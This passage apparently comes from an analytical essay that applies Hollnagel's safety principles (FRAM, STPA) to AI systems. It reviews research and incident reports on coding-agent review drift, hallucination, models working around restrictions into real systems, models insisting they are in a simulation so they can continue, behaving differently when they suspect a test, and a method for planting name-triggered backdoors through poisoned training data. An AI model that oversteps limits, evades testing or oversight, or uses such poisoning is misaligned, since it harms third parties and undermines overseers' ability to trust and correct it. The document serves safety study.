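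Codebase saturation is slower and harder to see. The agent writes code, the developer submits it, the reviewer accepts it, and the agent then reads the codebase as context for its next task. Suppose the agent wrongly treats a security check as redundant and leaves it out. The code works, so the reviewer accepts it. The agent also writes the tests, and they pass without the check. A few months later the codebase has thirty similar pieces of code, and a reviewer who compares a new change with the existing code finds that it fits. Following the house style and reusing existing tests are good habits, but they are weaker safeguards when both the style and the tests came from the agent.

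The last pattern concerns the explanation the agent supplies with its code. The agent describes what a change is for, the developer passes the description on, and the reviewer reads it before or alongside the code. Each of these actions is helpful or sensible, but as a result the reviewer tends to confirm that the code does what the explanation claims, and may not ask what else the code does. Carlucci and colleagues think this happens to careful reviewers too, so giving them more time would not be enough.

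This is a plausible claim about psychology, but they have not measured how strong the effect is in code review. A company could measure it by planting defects in some changes and withholding the explanation from half of the reviewers. If the explanation helps reviewers find some kinds of defect but makes them miss others, the company would do better to have them read the code before the explanation than to abolish explanations.

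### What FRAM added to STPA

Another method in the paper was Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the hazard analysis associated with Leveson. An STPA analyst draws the system as a hierarchy of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback. For each command, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if the controller fails to give it, gives it when it is inappropriate, gives it at the wrong time, or applies it for too long or too briefly. The analyst then works out how each of these could happen.

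For example, the company's safety team can shut down an agent. The command is unsafe if it comes after the agent has done damage, which might happen because approval is slow or because the alert sat in a queue. As in FRAM, nothing has to break in either case. But STPA starts from the commands that should keep the system safe, whereas FRAM starts from the ordinary variation in the work. The STPA analysis identified the late shutdown, and the FRAM analysis traced how a late risk score leaves the reviewer to decide without it.

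Carlucci and colleagues conclude that FRAM shows how a well-designed set of controls can degrade through ordinary use. That seems right, but much of the evidence for these problems is also in their STPA results, which include controllers who trust an agent too much because it has performed well, people who stop reacting after repeated harmless alarms, and warnings lost among routine data. Each of the FRAM patterns also leads to a hazard on the STPA list. FRAM mainly added an account of how these problems combine over months, and in particular how one policy function can weaken four others at once.

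Even this comparison is not entirely fair to STPA. The researchers' STPA model had only three controllers (the safety team, the software engineer and the agent), and none was dedicated to keeping policies up to date. An analyst who added such a controller might also have found the drift.

They did notice the missing job with their remaining method, which checks published plans for gaps. Public documents describe several safeguards without specifying who maintains the policies behind them. The documents also name someone who may widen an AI system's deployment before a full audit, but no one who may narrow it. The companies may have people in these roles. If they don't, settings could loosen with no one responsible for tightening them again.

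### What a company could measure

An auditor can learn from a company's published safety framework that code review exists, but not whether reviewers still have time to do it. Carlucci and colleagues therefore recommend that companies regularly report operational figures, and that regulators consider requiring them to do so. One such figure is review load, the number of agent-written pull requests relative to how many reviewers can handle, reported together with spot checks on review quality. If pull requests triple and the reviewers' total time stays the same, each request gets a third as much time, even though the written review policy hasn't changed.

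They also want companies to count exceptions to permissions and access restrictions, and to record the age of each. If an exception granted for a week is still in force after a year, probably nobody has reviewed it. Another measure is the delay between an alert and an intervention, which an auditor could compare with how quickly agents' changes enter the codebase. Since some of these figures could help an attacker, the researchers suggest that companies publish summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence.

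These measures suit correlated drift best. Spot checks on reviews might also reveal reviewers who rely too much on the agent's explanations, if the checker has not read the explanations first. Codebase saturation would be harder to detect, because none of the recommended figures shows how much of the test suite the agents wrote. A company worried about this would need to track that share separately, and perhaps keep some tests that only people write.

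## Whether the principle holds for AI models themselves

In the coding-agent study, the agent was one part of a system, and most of the problems arose in how people reviewed and monitored its work. The study therefore leaves open whether the equivalence principle also describes a model's own behaviour. Hollnagel's claim is about people and organisations, and he accepts that a technical component may simply work or fail. Anyone who applies the principle to a language model has to argue that the model is more like a person than a technical component.

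### What FRAM takes for granted

An engineer can test a pump against its specification, but nobody has a specification that lists the right response to every request a model might receive. In that respect the model is clearly more like the nurse, which helps the case for extending the principle. Carlucci and colleagues drop FRAM's assumption that technology varies little, and they suggest that the method may need a formal extension for functions that are neither human nor technological in the traditional sense.

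The other assumption they found strained is more of a problem. In FRAM, variability comes from people and systems doing their best under imperfect conditions. An agent that adapted its behaviour to get past the safeguards would violate this assumption. An embezzling bookkeeper makes his accounts look normal, so an auditor who studies his ordinary months will learn mostly what he wants her to learn. Carlucci and colleagues accept that this restricts FRAM in adversarial cases. The same problem restricts the equivalence principle, because ordinary good behaviour is informative only if it isn't staged.

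The researchers in the four cases below were not testing Hollnagel's principle, so what their findings imply for it is an inference.

### False answers

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces false answers to the ordinary statistics of training. In the first stage of training, a model learns to produce plausible text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, and a model has little chance of learning a birthday that appears only once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model at this stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

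Later training and testing reward guessing. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. A model that has no idea of someone's birthday will be right about once in 365 guesses. It produces that right answer in the same way as the wrong ones, so the principle holds literally in this case.

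Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right (at exactly 75%, the expected gain of 0.75 equals the expected loss of 0.25 × 3). For this to work well, something inside the model has to distinguish questions it is likely to answer correctly from those it isn't.

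*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes something like Hollnagel's equivalence in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers traced "features", patterns of activity inside the model that correspond roughly to concepts. Some features push the model by default towards saying that it can't answer, and a familiar name activates others that suppress this default. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the default was suppressed and the model answered "basketball". The default stayed active when they used an invented name, Michael Batkin. When they artificially activated the features for familiar names in the Batkin question, the model made up an answer.

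The same thing can happen without any interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. The likely explanation is that his name was familiar enough to switch off the default, although the model didn't know his papers. So the true answer about Jordan and the false one about Karpathy both depended on the default being switched off. But the two cases already differed before the model answered, because it had retrieved the right fact only for Jordan. Similarly, the cook in the curry example opened both jars in the same way, but only one label listed shrimp.

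So a success and a failure can share a mechanism and still differ in a way that someone could detect in time. It is unclear how often this happens. These findings come from a few prompts on one older model, and the tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried.

### Agents that work around obstacles

An agent that gives up at the first error message is not very useful. Suppose a user asks an agent to compile a table of prices, and one page won't load. The agent finds an archived copy, and the user is pleased. The next day the page is behind a paywall, and the agent gets around that too. Someone who saw only the second day might conclude that the agent disregards rules, when it had treated the paywall as an obstacle to work around, just like the page that wouldn't load.

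Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes real cases of this general kind. Claude models took actions on real websites that nobody had intended, mostly by working around a restriction when they should have stopped. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. The persistence that completes tasks is probably at least part of the reason for the overreach. But Anthropic did not disclose how many incidents it found, how many transcripts it reviewed or what share of runs involved such behaviour, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. Without those figures, outsiders cannot compare the incidents with the runs that went well, just as the hospital reviewers who had only accident files could not compare accidents with ordinary work.

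Two other findings help a little. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that models used various misconfigurations in the company's sandboxes, the isolated environments where it tests them, without compromising any outside system. Models therefore sometimes exploit a gap without causing harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that one model went beyond the intended scope of a hacking exercise in 9 of 43 runs at the UK AI Security Institute, affecting real people and organisations. The other 34 runs provide a comparison group, which accident files lack.

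The best evidence comes from Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four more serious incidents, in which models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic reran some of the models from chosen points in the transcripts, sometimes after editing the evidence in front of them. Repeated reruns can show what else a model might have done in the same situation, which investigators can't test with people.

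One research model had broken into outside systems but stopped as soon as it realised they were real. In most of the reruns it carried on, so Anthropic thinks the good ending may have been luck. This strongly supports the reading of Hollnagel in which the same course of action can end well or badly. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, knew that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, as Hollnagel would expect when conditions change.

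Claude Mythos 5 fits the principle less well. It repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation despite good evidence that it wasn't, and clearer evidence hardly changed what it did until that evidence was unambiguous. But fresh copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them the same pieces of evidence one at a time. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. That looks more like a specific fault than an ordinary adjustment, although Anthropic could find no single root cause in the model's training.

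The fault also seems to be at least partly removable. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models were willing about 30% of the time. Hollnagel objects to "find and fix" because whatever is removed may also have contributed to the successes. Anthropic could test this by training a model to stop at restrictions and then measuring how many legitimate tasks it still completes. If the number hardly falls, overreach can be removed without losing useful persistence, and "find and fix" is the right approach.

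### Hidden backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its prompt. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, created one by training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on lists of numbers. Another copy of the model, instructed to answer only in German, had written 5,000 poisoned lists for a user called Michael, none of which contained any German. A model trained on the poisoned lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, which the original model had written for other users or for no named user, the trained model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

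Oddly, clean data can strengthen a poison. Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that in the poisoned lists the name Michael always appears together with the task of continuing a list, so the model can learn to associate German with either one. It tends to associate German with the task, the more prominent feature, so a later request for a short story doesn't trigger German. Training on clean lists teaches the model that the task doesn't go with German, so it associates German with the name instead.

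They express this in a simple regression model. The share of the trait that appears when a prompt contains the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c reflect how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger, and a is much the smaller. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give an L of about 3% on their own and about 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean ones. The formula gets the general shape right, but it can't explain why a different model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German habit from about 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data at all.

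The equivalence principle fits the backdoor poorly. The backdoor has a specific cause, and the poison contributes nothing to the model's normal answers to Alice. Removing the names from all the examples eliminated the German in each of the nine settings tested. Hollnagel rejects the "hypothesis of different causes" for human work, but it is largely correct here.

Even so, nobody could have found the cause by inspecting the parts separately, because the poisoned lists looked harmless and were harmless on their own. In that respect the backdoor forms in a way that resembles functional resonance, though Clarke and colleagues don't make this comparison. They also produced a weaker version of the effect with more worrying behaviour. They trained the model on examples of cheating on a grading script, under a prompt that asked it to cheat, and 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions under the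 same prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When clean examples made up 80% of the data, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary prompt it stayed at 4.5%, so a tester who used only ordinary prompts would have seen nothing wrong.

### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic found a hint of this when it asked Mythos 5 follow-up questions about its cybersecurity incident. The model was more willing to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. If a model's beliefs about who is watching also affect what it does, its good conduct in tests and in use comes from partly different processes, and testers can't infer one from the other.

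Tests could provide much less evidence about a model if it behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 tests that resemble real use, its failure rate in real use is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. But if it suspected a test in 900 of them and behaved differently for that reason, only the other 100 are informative, and 100 good results can rule out only failure rates above about 3% at the same confidence level.

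Testers also cannot assume that suspicion of being tested makes a model look better than it is. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might have behaved better if they had believed they were on the real internet. But even on the real internet, they might have convinced themselves, as Mythos 5 did, that it was a simulation.

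A model may also have a good record because it lacks the skill to do harm or because something prevents it, rather than because it has good intentions. Anthropic believes that the cybersecurity incidents would not have happened if the exercises had run without internet access, as intended. A long series of uneventful exercises may therefore be evidence only that the isolation held, and little evidence of what the models would do without it. Leveson's warning that uneventful operation can give people false confidence applies here.

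### Benchmarks that count failures

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or only on pass/fail rates. These rates do not show why a model passed. An agent that stops at a restriction passes, but so may one that tries unsuccessfully to get around it. A better benchmark would record such attempts whether or not they succeed. It would also record how often the agent completes legitimate tasks, because an agent could avoid all violations by refusing everything.

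A failure rate also means little unless we know how often such requests occur in ordinary use. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common those requests are in real conversations. They apply this to an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, which failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 15.2% of those for sexual content, a sevenfold difference. But requests for sexual content were also more than a hundred times as common in the conversations they used. Their formula therefore gives roughly 1 unrefused request for sexual content in 110 queries, against 1 in 90,000 for self-harm, a difference of about 800 times. (Their own table gives a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from the formula.) The calculation ignores severity, and a single bad answer about self-harm could matter far more than many answers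 with sexual content.

A test can reveal only the failures it provokes, however well the results are counted. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of the benchmarks cover only risks that their designers had already defined, and a backdoor stays hidden unless someone tries its trigger. Anthropic did not foresee the cybersecurity incidents from its pre-release tests because none had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs about whether the setting was simulated or real. The company has since added such a test. It expects other gaps to remain and considers it an open research problem to build evaluations that represent how a model behaves in real use.
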